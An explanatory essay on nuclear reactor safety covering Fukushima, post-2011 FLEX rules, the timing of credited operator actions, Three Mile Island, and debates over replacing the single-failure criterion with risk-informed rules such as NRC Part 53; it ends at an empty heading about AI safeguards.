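At 2:46 pm on March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut all the grid connections to the six-reactor Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Units 1 to 3, which were running, shut down automatically. Twelve of the 13 emergency diesel generators started; the other was under maintenance. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 meters high reached buildings that stood 10 meters above the sea. The owner, TEPCO, had most recently based its tsunami protection on a wave of about 6 meters.

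The water destroyed the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators and flooded the basements that held generators, switchgear and batteries. Two air-cooled generators serving Units 2 and 4 were elsewhere and survived, but the switchgear that should have distributed their power had flooded. A third, at Unit 6, survived along with its switchgear. Operators connected it to Unit 5 as well, and both reactors reached a safe shutdown.

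Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power, which cut off most of their instruments and the remote control of their valves. Unit 1 had isolation condensers, an early form of the system in the BWRX-300. Operators had been switching the condensers on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and they were off when the tsunami struck. The loss of battery power triggered logic that closed some of the condensers' valves, and the crew could no longer tell whether the valves were open. The fuel began to melt that evening. Unit 2's steam-driven pump ran without control power for nearly three days. Unit 3's batteries survived and kept its steam-driven pumps running until early on March 13, but nobody had restored other cooling by then.

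The severe-accident measures of level 4 needed the same supplies. Crews needed electricity and compressed air to open the containment vent valves, so they gathered car batteries and a portable compressor while radiation rose. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of Units 1 and 3. The Unit 4 building also exploded, although its reactor held no fuel, because hydrogen from Unit 3 reached it through ventilation pipes joined at a shared stack. At level 5, the off-site emergency center about 5 km away had lost power and communications and had no filters against radioactive dust, so its staff left on March 15.

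One flood disabled levels 3 and 4, and the earthquake and the release weakened level 5. Separate batteries for each train did not help, because the trains and the layers were in the same low location. The most important decision was the assumed wave height, which belongs to level 1.

### Portable equipment and the rules after 2011

In March 2012 the NRC ordered owners to prepare for the loss of all alternating current and of normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site at once. Plans could no longer count on a neighboring unit's generator. The industry's answer, known as FLEX, has three phases:

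1. The crew uses installed steam-driven pumps and batteries, and switches off less important loads to make the batteries last. A battery that can supply 300 amperes for four hours lasts about 12 hours at 100 amperes.
2. The crew connects portable pumps and generators that the owner stores on site. The owner needs one set per reactor plus a spare, which is the N+1 rule applied to a whole layer, and each main connection has an alternative.
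3. Depots in Memphis and Phoenix send larger equipment, which should arrive within 24 hours.

A separate order required stronger vents on boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima. In 2019 the NRC turned the FLEX requirements into a permanent rule, section 50.155. The commissioners voted three to two to drop a proposed requirement that the equipment withstand reassessed floods and earthquakes, and left those hazards to plant-by-plant review. The dissenters' objection is serious because at Fukushima, flooding beyond an outdated estimate disabled equipment that otherwise worked.

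The European Commission (2013) reported on the stress tests, safety checks of the EU's plants that it had launched with national regulators. WENRA's *RHWG Report on updated RLs* (November 2013) added natural hazards as a new subject in its safety reference levels for existing plants. France relied less on portable equipment and required an additional large diesel generator for each reactor, protected against extreme floods and earthquakes.

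A permanently installed generator starts faster and needs fewer people, but an event more severe than it was designed for can destroy it. Portable equipment can come from a safe distance, but an exhausted crew that is already running levels 3 and 4 may have to drag hoses through debris. The American strategy also assumes working batteries, although owners must prepare to read key instruments by hand with portable meters in case the batteries fail.

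## When operator action may be counted

Portable pumps and generators help only if a crew connects them in time. Many plants also depend on operators during design-basis accidents, for example to switch the emergency pumps to another water source. An applicant can seek credit for such an action, but must show that the crew would have enough time and would reliably do it correctly. Regulators prefer to give no credit for operator action in the first minutes of an accident.

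### Why early protection is automatic

A pipe break or a loss of grid power can set off many alarms within minutes, most of them triggered by the fault's consequences rather than the fault itself. The crew has to find the cause while finishing or abandoning whatever it was doing. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for British inspectors, assumes that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, because they are under stress and do not yet understand what is happening. The risk of error falls as they get time to think.

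In a 1982 estimate described in *Item B-17*, NRC staff assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic safety controls fail once in 10,000. The staff used these assumed rates to rank safety issues and did not measure them. A second operator adds less protection than a second pump, because both operators read the same displays and talk to each other.

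Operators can also make an accident worse, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut back the emergency water. The IAEA's design standard therefore requires an assessment of how a wrong diagnosis or a misused control could make an event worse. British inspectors expect designs to prevent operators from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly to a protection signal. Operators may still start a system early, or step in if it fails.

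### The 30-minute rule

WENRA expects that no operator will have to start a safety system in the first 30 minutes after the initiating event. Owners of existing reactors must justify any exception and back it with written procedures that crews regularly practice on a full simulator. IAEA guidance gives examples of the minimum delay an analysis might assume: 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

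ONR also uses about 30 minutes, but counts from when the crew receives an indication that the plant needs a safety system. It has no 60-minute rule. If someone has to open a valve in another building, the analyst allows at least 30 minutes for the control room to detect and diagnose the event, then adds the time for travel and work.

ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle that makes designers provide automatic systems large enough to work without operators for a while. Nobody derived the figure from a systematic study of how long operators need. By the decay-heat formula used earlier, a core that produced 3,000 MW boils away about 17 tonnes of water in the first 10 minutes after shutdown and about 40 tonnes in the first 30. A designer who could count on operators refilling the tank after 10 minutes instead of 30 would need less than half as much water in it.

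The rule covers design-basis accidents. Probabilistic and severe-accident analyses use realistic times, although ONR advises caution about early operator action in a severe accident, which crews have experienced only in exercises. Simple tasks can also justify an exception. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane, so an analysis might credit that action in much less than 30 minutes.

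### The American intervals

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) instead set minimum times that depend on the event. Its *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), usually known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, gives the shortest times an analysis may assume, not predictions of how fast a crew will be. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the intervals, which are based on simulator measurements from 1984. In the table, $n$ is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch.

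| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor-year | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 5 minutes | $1+n$ minutes | 7 minutes |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 minutes | $3+n$ minutes | 14 minutes |
| $10^{-6}$ to 0.01 | 20 minutes | $5+n$ minutes | 26 minutes |

Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant-design company, consider Korea's uniform 30-minute wait before operator action may be counted too conservative. Their example is a break in the letdown line, which carries reactor coolant away for cleaning. The analysis for the American reference design credited an operator with stopping the leak after 10 minutes, while the analyses for the Korean plants based on it assumed 30 minutes. The longer delay increases the calculated release, even though the pipe and the crew's task are similar. They concede that someone would still have to check whether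 the American intervals suit Korean plants.

Under a further condition in the standard, which the NRC quoted to plant owners in 1997, an operator may perform a safety-related action only if one wrong manipulation would not push the plant past its design limits. This applies the idea of the single-failure criterion to people. If turning one wrong switch would drain the only water tank, the action cannot be counted, however much time the operator has.

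The NRC never adopted the standard as its general answer. In 1995 agency staff proposed endorsing it to settle which time-critical actions plants should automate, a question open since 1978. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against this because it could not review the technical basis, according to its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). Staff closed the question in 2000 with no new requirement. They relied on better training, plant-specific simulators and symptom-based procedures, which tell operators how to respond to readings such as a falling water level before they have identified the accident.

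The NRC still accepts the standard as one way to break a task into steps, but warns that the standard's time intervals come from analog controls and may not fit a computerized control room. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), contains methods for calculating, validating and tracking how long manual actions take.

### Time available against time required

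The general American test is in Chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan. NRC (2016) sets no fixed waiting time there, and no limit beyond which an action is so slow that it needs no evaluation. The applicant compares two times. The time available comes from a calculation of how the plant behaves, under the same rules as the accident analysis. The time required comes from a study of what the crew has to do. The action can earn credit if

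$$t_{\text{required}}+t_{\text{margin}}<t_{\text{available}}$$

and if the crew can also perform it correctly and reliably.

Suppose emergency feedwater pumps draw from a tank that empties 40 minutes after its low-level alarm. To connect a second tank, an operator has to open two valves by hand in another building.

| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The crew notices and acknowledges the alarm | 1 |
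| Diagnosis | It checks a second level gauge and finds the right procedure | 5 |
| Decision | The supervisor orders the change of tanks | 2 |
| Travel | An operator walks to the valves | 6 |
| Action | The operator opens both valves | 5 |
| Confirmation | The control room sees water flowing from the second tank | 3 |
| Total | | 22 |

This leaves 18 minutes, but the applicant has to justify the margin. One method the NRC accepts is to set the margin equal to the time needed for the slowest recovery from any single credible mistake. Suppose the operator opens the wrong valve and the control room sees no flow at the confirmation step. Recovery takes 12 minutes: 1 for a radio call, 3 to walk to the right valve, 5 to open it and 3 to confirm again. Adding this to the original 22 minutes gives 34, so the action passes with 6 of the 40 available minutes to spare. Because the 18-minute gap is under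 30 minutes, reviewers would examine the claim more closely.

The same action fails under the British rule, because the analyst must allow 30 minutes for the crew to detect, diagnose and decide, even though they need only 8. With 6 minutes of travel and 5 of work, the valves are open after 41 minutes, when the tank is already empty. ONR would expect the designer of a new plant to fit a larger tank or an automatic valve. The owner of an existing plant could still argue that neither is reasonably practicable and that the crew can do the job safely in time.

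### How a missing gauge or a second task removes the credit

The 22 minutes start with an alarm. The analysis may include only displays and controls that would work in the event, so the analyst may not use that alarm if the event cuts power to the tank's level sensor. The crew might then depend on someone reading a gauge at the tank every 30 minutes. In the worst case, the level falls just after a reading, and the crew learns of it half an hour late and connects the second tank after about 52 minutes. If the event disabled only the flow display, the crew might not discover that the operator had opened the wrong valve.

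A second task has a similar effect. Suppose the same operator must first spend 15 minutes switching off equipment to save the batteries. The two tasks take 37 minutes, and the 12-minute margin brings the total to 49, which is too long. The NRC requires the analysis to assume the minimum crew that the license allows. If the action needs another person, the applicant must justify that this person would be available and include the time it takes to call them in.

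In the same chapter, NRC warns that a heavy workload makes performance "fragile" even when the crew finishes on time, because any new complication can cause the crew to delay or miss a step. Too little work can also be a problem, because operators who mainly watch automatic systems may lose attention and notice a fault late.

### Proving the claim

The applicant first estimates how long each step takes, using interviews, operating records, mock-ups of the controls or a panel of experts. Expert estimates are prone to bias, so the applicant has to collect them in a structured way and state how uncertain they are. A separate group then checks the estimate, for example by walking through the procedure at the controls. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, this group should use at least two methods.

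The main proof is a real-time test on a simulator that reproduces the plant's control room. All the plant's crews take part, staffed by the people who would normally do the job and hold the required licenses, and they follow the written procedure. Actions outside the control room take place on the real equipment or an accurate copy, and the test must account for poor lighting, locked doors, heat and difficulty communicating. The displays the crew depends on must survive the accident, a requirement covered by the environmental qualification of equipment.

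The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must stay below the time available. Suppose five crews connect the second tank in 18, 19, 20, 21 and 29 minutes. The average is 21.4 minutes, within the estimate of 22. But the slowest crew's time plus the 12-minute margin is 41 minutes, which is not below the time available, so the claim fails. The applicant would have to change the design or the procedure and test again, or automate the action.

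After crews pass the initial test, the owner has to keep checking that they can still do the task and protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes. Designers also need training on which actions the analysis depends on, so that they don't move a switch or remove an alarm without realizing the consequence.

### Two claims that the NRC rejected

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned owners that some plants had replaced automatic functions with operator actions, or had shortened the time allowed for an action, without enough thought about human performance. Operator action may not normally replace automatic protection of a plant's safety limits. If an owner uses manual action because automatic equipment is out of order, the agency expects the owner to do so only until the equipment is repaired.

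At Prairie Island in Minnesota, tests in 1995 showed that an emergency intake line could not deliver enough river water to the cooling pumps after an earthquake. The owner decided that operators would shut off water to less important equipment. The plan relied on the assumption that an ordinary canal, not built to withstand the earthquake, would survive for at least an hour to give them time. The NRC took enforcement action because the owner had changed the design basis without approval.

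The dispute at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey concerned the switch from the emergency water tank to the water that collects in the containment after a leak. Part of this was automatic, but operators had to perform more than ten steps. In 1996 the owner revised the procedure on the basis that operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small break. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the most difficult case, in which a valve failed to close by itself, so the crews who tested the timing had never faced it. The owner's analysis also left out plausible operator mistakes. The NRC found the justification inadequate.

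### Manual backup for digital systems

An applicant can also propose operator action as the diverse backup in case every channel of a digital protection system fails at once. In earlier interim guidance, the NRC allowed this only if the plant did not need the protective action for at least 30 minutes. The NRC now uses the Chapter 18 time test instead, so an action needed after 20 minutes could qualify if crews reliably finish it in 5 minutes and the margin is adequate.

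Passing the time test is not enough, since the failed computers may also feed the displays. The NRC's Branch Technical Position on digital systems requires that the equipment operators use be of adequate quality, within reach in the conditions of the event, and unlikely to fail from the same cause. The simulator trials should include several kinds of computer failure and false or missing displays, because a crew that knows in advance that the computers have failed will diagnose the problem much faster than one that sees a normal-looking screen.

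### NuScale and three days without operators

Passive designs are meant to work for 72 hours without operator action, so the safety analysis should not need to credit any during that time. By the earlier formula, a 3,000 MW core gives off enough decay heat in 72 hours to boil away about 1,700 tonnes of water, so a large passive plant needs big pools or tanks. The applicant also has to show that no slowly developing problem will defeat the design while operators take no action.

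*Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of NRC's final safety evaluation of NuScale's small reactor, confirms that the company credits no operator action in either its accident analysis or its analysis of digital failures. Only two operator actions mattered enough in the risk assessment to need special treatment, and trained operators completed both within the assumed times in simulator tests. NRC staff watched two of the seven weeks of tests.

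The dispute arose when NuScale sought an exemption from Criterion 33, the rule on small leaks. NuScale argued that an operator would notice the leak and follow the operating limits, and it proposed to analyze the leak under normal conditions. The staff refused, so the company's 2020 boron calculations assumed no help from operators. The calculations also had to allow for uncertainties.

Staff disagreed with parts of those calculations and ran their own. They found one case, combining a small break with unusually cold water in the surrounding pool and the least favorable valve settings, in which the water level fell below a set of holes that keep borated water mixing inside the vessel. Staff had refused to rely on the operators, but they accepted the design for this case by assuming that every control rod would go in, where the usual analysis assumes that one sticks. Their reason was that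 such a combination was very unlikely.

An NRC reviewer, Dr. Lu, formally disagreed with the draft evaluation for the opposite reason, that operators might do something wrong. If they restarted the ordinary injection system after hours of emergency cooling, it could push water with very little boron into the core. He estimated that this could add 21 "dollars" of reactivity within a minute. One dollar is enough to make the power surge faster than control rods can respond.

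Dr. Lu's supervisor at the NRC replied in writing that restarting the system would take several deliberate steps, and that no sensible procedure would call for them at such a time. He treated a restart as an operator error that belongs in the risk assessment and not in the single-failure analysis. A separate study by the agency's research office found that injection could cause such a surge only in very specific and highly unlikely circumstances.

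The supervisor's distinction is reasonable, since an analysis that assumed every possible sequence of wrong actions could never be finished. But the argument depends on procedures that a future owner had not yet written. An accident analysis that leaves out operators also omits the harm they might do, so giving no credit for operator action is not necessarily the most cautious approach.

### When crews do better than the analysis

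Operators have saved plants with methods that no licensing analysis would have counted. At Browns Ferry in 1975, they cooled the core with ordinary condensate pumps. The 2011 tsunami disabled most of the seawater cooling at Fukushima Daini, a few miles south of the plant that melted down. Workers restored it by laying about 9 kilometers of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day, and all four reactors shut down safely. Critics of the time rules can fairly say that it is unrealistic for a calculation to assume nobody acts for half an hour.

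But the rules do not forbid early action. In Britain, ONR expects designs to let operators step in during the first 30 minutes if a safety system fails. The rules do not allow a plant to be built that needs such a rescue. The successful rescues are also a biased sample, because crews at Fukushima Daiichi improvised with similar determination and could not save three reactors.

In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main feedwater. An operator trying to start the emergency supply early pressed the wrong two buttons and shut it off from both steam generators, and the emergency pumps then tripped. Other operators ran to the pumps and valves and got water flowing again after about 12 minutes. The crew worsened the accident and then ended it within the period in which European rules would not have credited operator action.

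The decision to automate more of the crew's work in existing plants depends partly on cost. In 1982 the NRC estimated that automating half of the early manual actions and a fifth of the later ones would cost $72 million for 143 plants, or about $500,000 each, and would reduce core-melt frequency by about $4\times10^{-7}$ per reactor-year. The staff acknowledged that a more detailed study could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

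## Accidents the criterion does not cover, and proposals to replace it

A plant that passes the single-failure test can survive each accident on its list after losing one component and everything that depends on it. The test does not measure how likely the plant is to lose more than that. Suppose one plant has two emergency pumps that each fail once in 100 demands, and another has two that each fail once in 10. Both pass, but if the pumps fail independently, the first plant loses both in one accident in 10,000 and the second in one in 100.

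Some critics find the single-failure criterion too weak because real accidents combine several failures with human error, while others find it too strict because owners pay for protection against combinations that will almost never happen. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), a letter to the NRC's chairman, accepts both criticisms. The committee wrote that searching for the worst single failure had produced generally robust designs, but warned that redundancy alone may not be enough against common-cause failures, several independent failures, the loss of support systems, damage to equipment in one place, or repeated human errors.

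### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 am on March 28, 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania while the reactor was at 97% power. The table compares what happened next with the single-failure analysis.

| Time after the pumps stopped | What happened | Did the analysis cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Rising pressure opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that regulates coolant pressure | No, the valve was not safety-related |
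| 8 seconds | The control rods dropped | Yes |
| 13 seconds | The pressure had fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open | Only in the sense that small pipe breaks were on the list |
| Until 8 minutes | Closed valves blocked both emergency feedwater lines | No, one error had disabled both lines |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection pumps started automatically | Yes |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stopped one injection pump and cut the flow from the other | No |
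| 73 to 101 minutes | Operators stopped the main coolant pumps, which were shaking because steam had mixed with the water | Only with injection running |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | An operator closed a backup valve, which ended the leak | No |

A control-room light for the relief valve went out when the electrical signal holding the valve open ended, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve had closed. The pipe downstream was hot, which should have suggested a leak, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the crew was used to high temperature readings.

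The water-level gauge on the pressurizer was also misleading. The leak was at the top of this tank, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up into it, so the level rose while the reactor was losing coolant. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel. Operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure can jump without a cushion of steam. When they saw the level rise, they cut the injection flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and the NRC estimated an average dose of about 1 millirem to the two million people nearby, less than the dose from a chest X-ray.

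If the crew had left the injection pumps running, the core would have stayed covered. The analysis was right about the equipment, but it did not consider that operators might turn off working pumps because they had misunderstood the plant's condition. Even a rule requiring analysis of two equipment failures would probably not have covered this.

The division between safety-related and ordinary equipment also contributed. According to a June 2005 NRC transcript, committee member Mario Bonaca said that analyses before the accident never included the relief valve because it was not safety-related. President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny, had criticized the same division in 1979 and noted that applicants did not have to analyze two systems failing independently.

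A similar event had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the injection. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes. In early 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn owners against cutting the flow too early, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

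Afterwards, the NRC required a direct indication of the relief valve's position and more reliable emergency feedwater. Its review guidance set a target for the feedwater system of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. At the pump failure rates used earlier, two identical electric pumps would fail together about twice in 10,000 demands, so a system with two such pumps could meet the single-failure criterion and still miss this target.

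### Small breaks and ordinary disturbances

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed for the government, had already pointed to accidents of this kind. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors. The team studied the Surry pressurized-water plant in Virginia and the Peach Bottom boiling-water plant in Pennsylvania, and estimated that such reactors would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. These were its estimates for pipe breaks:

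| Diameter of the break | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | $10^{-4}$ |
| 2 to 6 inches | $3\times10^{-4}$ |
| ½ to 2 inches | $10^{-3}$ |

A small break drains the reactor more slowly than a large one, but both require pumps, and the small break is ten times as frequent in these estimates. Small breaks contributed most to the risk of a core melt at Surry, while transients (disturbances such as a loss of feedwater) contributed most at Peach Bottom. Regulators had written the emergency cooling rules around the large pipe break, which made up only a small part of the risk at either plant.

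One possible accident at Surry shows that a design with a spare component can still be vulnerable. Two check valves in series separated the high-pressure coolant from low-pressure pipes outside the containment. Either valve could hold the pressure alone, but one could fail unnoticed for years. If the other then failed, the coolant would burst the low-pressure pipes and escape. The study estimated that this would happen only about four times in a million reactor-years, but it was among the largest contributors to public risk because the release would bypass the containment. An analyst who assumed that undetectable failures had already happened, as the standards for electrical equipment require, would have found the weakness.

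The Reactor Safety Study's numbers were less reliable than its ranking of accidents. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. But the group agreed that transients, small breaks and human errors mattered, and found that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a transient at Three Mile Island became a small leak and then, through human error, a core melt.

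### The cost of very unlikely combinations

The criticism that the test is too strict usually starts with the large pipe break. The analyst assumes the break, the loss of the grid and the failure of a diesel generator. At the June 2005 meeting, committee member Stephen Rosen and Hossein Hamzehee of the NRC staff made a quick estimate of how often all three would coincide:

$$10^{-5}\times10^{-2}\times10^{-1}=10^{-8}$$

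By this calculation, the three events would coincide once in 100 million reactor-years. Committee member Dana Powers objected that they would not be independent in an earthquake. Rosen answered that designers build both the pipes and the diesels to withstand earthquakes, and another member, Richard Denning, thought only a huge earthquake could break the pipes. Denning also found an error in the calculation. It used the yearly frequency of losing the grid instead of the chance of losing the grid shortly after the break. That chance is much lower if the two events are unrelated, and higher if the sudden loss of the plant's output disturbs the grid.

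The combination is very unlikely on any of these views, but its exact frequency depends on rare events that could cause several of the failures at once. If an earthquake strong enough to cause all three struck once in 10 million reactor-years, it alone would make the combination ten times as frequent as estimated.

Better evidence comes from the NRC's plant risk models. The staff varied the redundancy of different systems and calculated the effect on core damage frequency. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that the effect differed by a factor of 100 between systems. Removing redundancy raised the frequency sharply in some cases and hardly at all in others, although the criterion requires a spare in every case. The calculation covers only core damage, so it would miss the benefit of a spare train that mainly protects the containment.

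The criterion also affects how owners run a plant. They repeat or confirm the safety calculations for each new load of fuel, and the failure assumed in those calculations uses up part of the margin below the 2,200°F cladding limit. Hamzehee told the committee that without this assumption owners might gain margin they could use for other purposes, such as running the reactor at higher power.

### The alternatives of 2005

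In March 2003 the Commission asked its staff to look for a broader change to the criterion. The staff responded in August 2005 with SECY-05-0138, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion*. The committee had reviewed a draft that June, which described four approaches.

| Approach | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Keep the criterion and change individual rules where risk results justify it | No consistent treatment across the rules |
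| Alternative 1 | Use the frequency of each accident sequence to decide which failures the accident analysis must assume | Needs a cutoff and a good risk model |
| Alternative 2 | Relax redundancy for safety-related systems that contribute little to risk | The accident analysis may still require the spare |
| Alternative 3 | Set a reliability target for each safety function | Hard to say when an owner has missed the target |

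Alternative 1 could add failures to the analysis as well as remove them. Hamzehee suggested a cutoff of $10^{-6}$ per reactor-year as a rough personal guess. Suppose a large pipe break happens once in 200,000 reactor-years and a given diesel fails once in 50 demands. The combination has a frequency of $10^{-7}$, so the analyst could drop it. Loss of the grid together with both diesels, at the rates used earlier for station blackout, has a frequency of about $2\times10^{-5}$, so the analyst would have to add it even though it involves two failures. The owner would also have to show that the excluded sequences were rare in total, because 100 sequences of $5\times10^{-7}$ each add up to $5\times10^{-5}$.

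Alternative 3 would base the required reliability on how often the plant needs the function. If $f$ is the frequency of the event and $F$ the highest acceptable frequency of the event combined with a failure of the function, the function may fail with a probability of at most

$$Q_{\max}=\frac{F}{f}$$

With $F=10^{-6}$, a disturbance that happens once in ten years requires a safety function that fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. Two identical pumps would not achieve this, so the designer would need a diverse system. For a pipe break that happens once in 100,000 years, one failure in 10 demands would be acceptable, and a single good pump would be enough.

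A reliability target is harder to enforce than a requirement for a second pump, which an inspector can check in a few minutes. If the target is one failure in 100 demands, a pump that exactly meets it still has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 tests, so one failure in 20 tests is only weak evidence that the owner has broken the rule.

The committee agreed with the staff that choosing an alternative was premature. The staff had not solved all the technical problems or received enough outside comment, so it was unclear whether the benefit would justify the cost. The committee also noted that Alternatives 2 and 3 might not work without some version of Alternative 1. For example, if an owner removed a spare train under Alternative 2, the plant would still fail an accident analysis that assumed the loss of the remaining train.

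The NRC moved the question into a larger project, a new Part 53 that would be an alternative to the existing licensing rules, and asked for comments on it in *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (May 2006). The agency deferred that project in 2007. It pursued the baseline approach through *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), a proposal to let owners analyze the largest pipe breaks without assuming a single failure or the loss of grid power, but never issued it as a final rule.

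### The Licensing Modernization Project

In June 2003, the Commission agreed that a reliability criterion could replace the single-failure criterion for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Utilities developed a method for this in the Licensing Modernization Project, which the Department of Energy supported. The Nuclear Energy Institute published the method in 2019 as *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (NEI 18-04).

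The applicant uses a risk assessment to list event sequences, estimates the frequency and dose of each, and compares them with a target that allows larger doses for rarer sequences. A sequence may contain any number of failures. It counts as a design-basis event if its frequency is between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ per year, and as a beyond-design-basis event if its frequency is between $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$ per year.

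Suppose a reactor has one passive cooling loop, and the plant needs it once in 100 years. If the loop fails once in 10,000 demands, the accident sequence has a frequency of $10^{-6}$ per year and is beyond-design-basis. If the loop fails once in 50 demands, the frequency is $2\times10^{-4}$ per year, so the dose has to meet the stricter limits for a design-basis event. The designer could add a second loop, prove that the first is more reliable, or show that the fuel retains its fission products without cooling.

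The method drops the criterion but does not rely on calculated risk alone. NEI combines the risk assessment with "structured prescriptive rules" for uncertainties the assessment does not address. One of its defense-in-depth guidelines is that the plant should not rely exclusively on any single feature, however robust. A panel reviews whether the layers are adequate, so the decision depends partly on judgment.

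### What Part 53 requires instead

The NRC returned to Part 53 after a 2019 law required a licensing framework for advanced reactors. The staff drafted Framework A, which relied on a risk assessment throughout, and Framework B, which used one mainly to confirm a deterministic analysis. Some companies preferred Framework B because they also wanted to sell their reactors in countries with deterministic rules. The IAEA's design standard, for example, includes the single-failure criterion. NRC's *Alternative Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Approaches to Advanced Reactor Regulation* (2024), a staff draft without official standing, reports that the Commission removed Framework B from the proposal and asked for options for placing it elsewhere.

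The final rule is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It contains no single-failure criterion. For events other than design-basis accidents, the rule in the eCFR requires equipment, people and programs to "maintain the necessary reliability" but sets no numerical target. Applicants must also propose measures of total risk and goals that the NRC accepts.

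In place of the criterion, section 53.250(c) forbids the safety analysis to rely on a single engineered feature, human action or program for these events, however robust it is. A plant whose fuel can survive the loss of its only cooling loop might meet this requirement but fail the single-failure criterion. The rule is closer to the BWRX-300 analysis than to a search for single component failures. In the BWRX-300 analysis, the designer assumes that a whole line of defense fails and checks the next one.

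According to NRC (2026), which answers comments on the proposed rule, the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted to extend this section to design-basis accidents. The NRC refused because Part 53 uses those accidents mainly to select safety-related equipment and set its requirements. Other commenters wanted to delete the section, and one called it a remnant of the single-failure criterion. The NRC replied that applicants could provide defense in depth without their designs having to withstand single failures as Part 50 defines them. The Breakthrough Institute, which favors nuclear power, still attributes such limits to "legacy assumptions" in *Part 53*.

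The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to include the traditional approach, with the criterion, as an option in Part 53. The NRC refused that too, because it had written Part 53 as the alternative to deterministic rules. Designers may still follow the criterion voluntarily to satisfy a foreign regulator, but they may end up with more equipment than either set of rules requires alone. The criterion remains in Part 50, although the July 2026 proposal would make departing from it easier.

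### Testing the case for the criterion

The criterion can be applied without failure data, as its defenders argue, because an analyst can assume a pump fails without knowing how often such pumps fail. This helps most with new components, which have no operating record from which to estimate a failure rate. Many reactors that might use Part 53 would have such components. But regulators have used judgments of probability to decide which failures analysts must assume. They exempted most check valves in older plants, and in 2019 they exempted NuScale's block valve from the assumption that it fails to close. Committee member George Apostolakis gave the example of the reactor vessel, which has no spare even though its failure would be catastrophic. Regulators accept this because they consider the failure extremely unlikely.

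The second argument is that the criterion is easy to check. A reviewer can see whether a second train exists and has its own battery, whereas a risk assessment contains thousands of estimates. Finding every shared dependency is harder, as the case of the emergency pumps with one common return line showed in 1986. The rule's wording can also cause disputes, as it did over NuScale's valve. The criterion is still easier to enforce than a reliability target.

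Defenders also say that the criterion protects against errors in the risk model. Suppose the model uses a pump failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, but the true rate is one in 100. A plant with one pump would lose cooling ten times as often as its owner expected. With two pumps and the shared failures estimated earlier, cooling would fail about twice in 10,000 accidents, still less often than the owner expected with one pump. A spare therefore protects against a wrong estimate for one component, but it gives little protection against an error that affects both pumps and none against a crew that turns them off.

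Graham Wallis, who chaired the committee in 2005, called the criterion a "stop-gap" for engineers who could not calculate the probability of failure. In the same meeting, Apostolakis described it as a way of imposing redundancy, and Bonaca added that it had also taught designers how their plants worked, because they had to remove one component at a time and follow the consequences. Risk assessments now provide much of that knowledge. But another member, John Sieber, warned that a risk model describes the plant as it is today. It may assume that an ordinary pump will work, but that does not oblige the owner to maintain the pump next year. The Licensing Modernization Project partly addresses this by setting reliability requirements for important equipment outside the safety-related class.

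In *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, Nourbakhsh, an adviser to the committee writing in a personal capacity, suggests combining the two methods by relying on calculated risk where uncertainty and potential harm are low, and on traditional defense in depth where they are high. By this reasoning, a valve with decades of records could be exempted from the single-failure test, while a new emergency cooling valve should have to pass it.

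Neither method deals with an accident that nobody has listed. One commenter on Part 53 asked the NRC to set up a group of experts to search past incidents for overlooked accidents. The agency considered this outside the rule's scope but noted that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews new reactor applications and can point out accident sequences that others have missed.

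## Which AI safeguards could be counted, and whether they fail together

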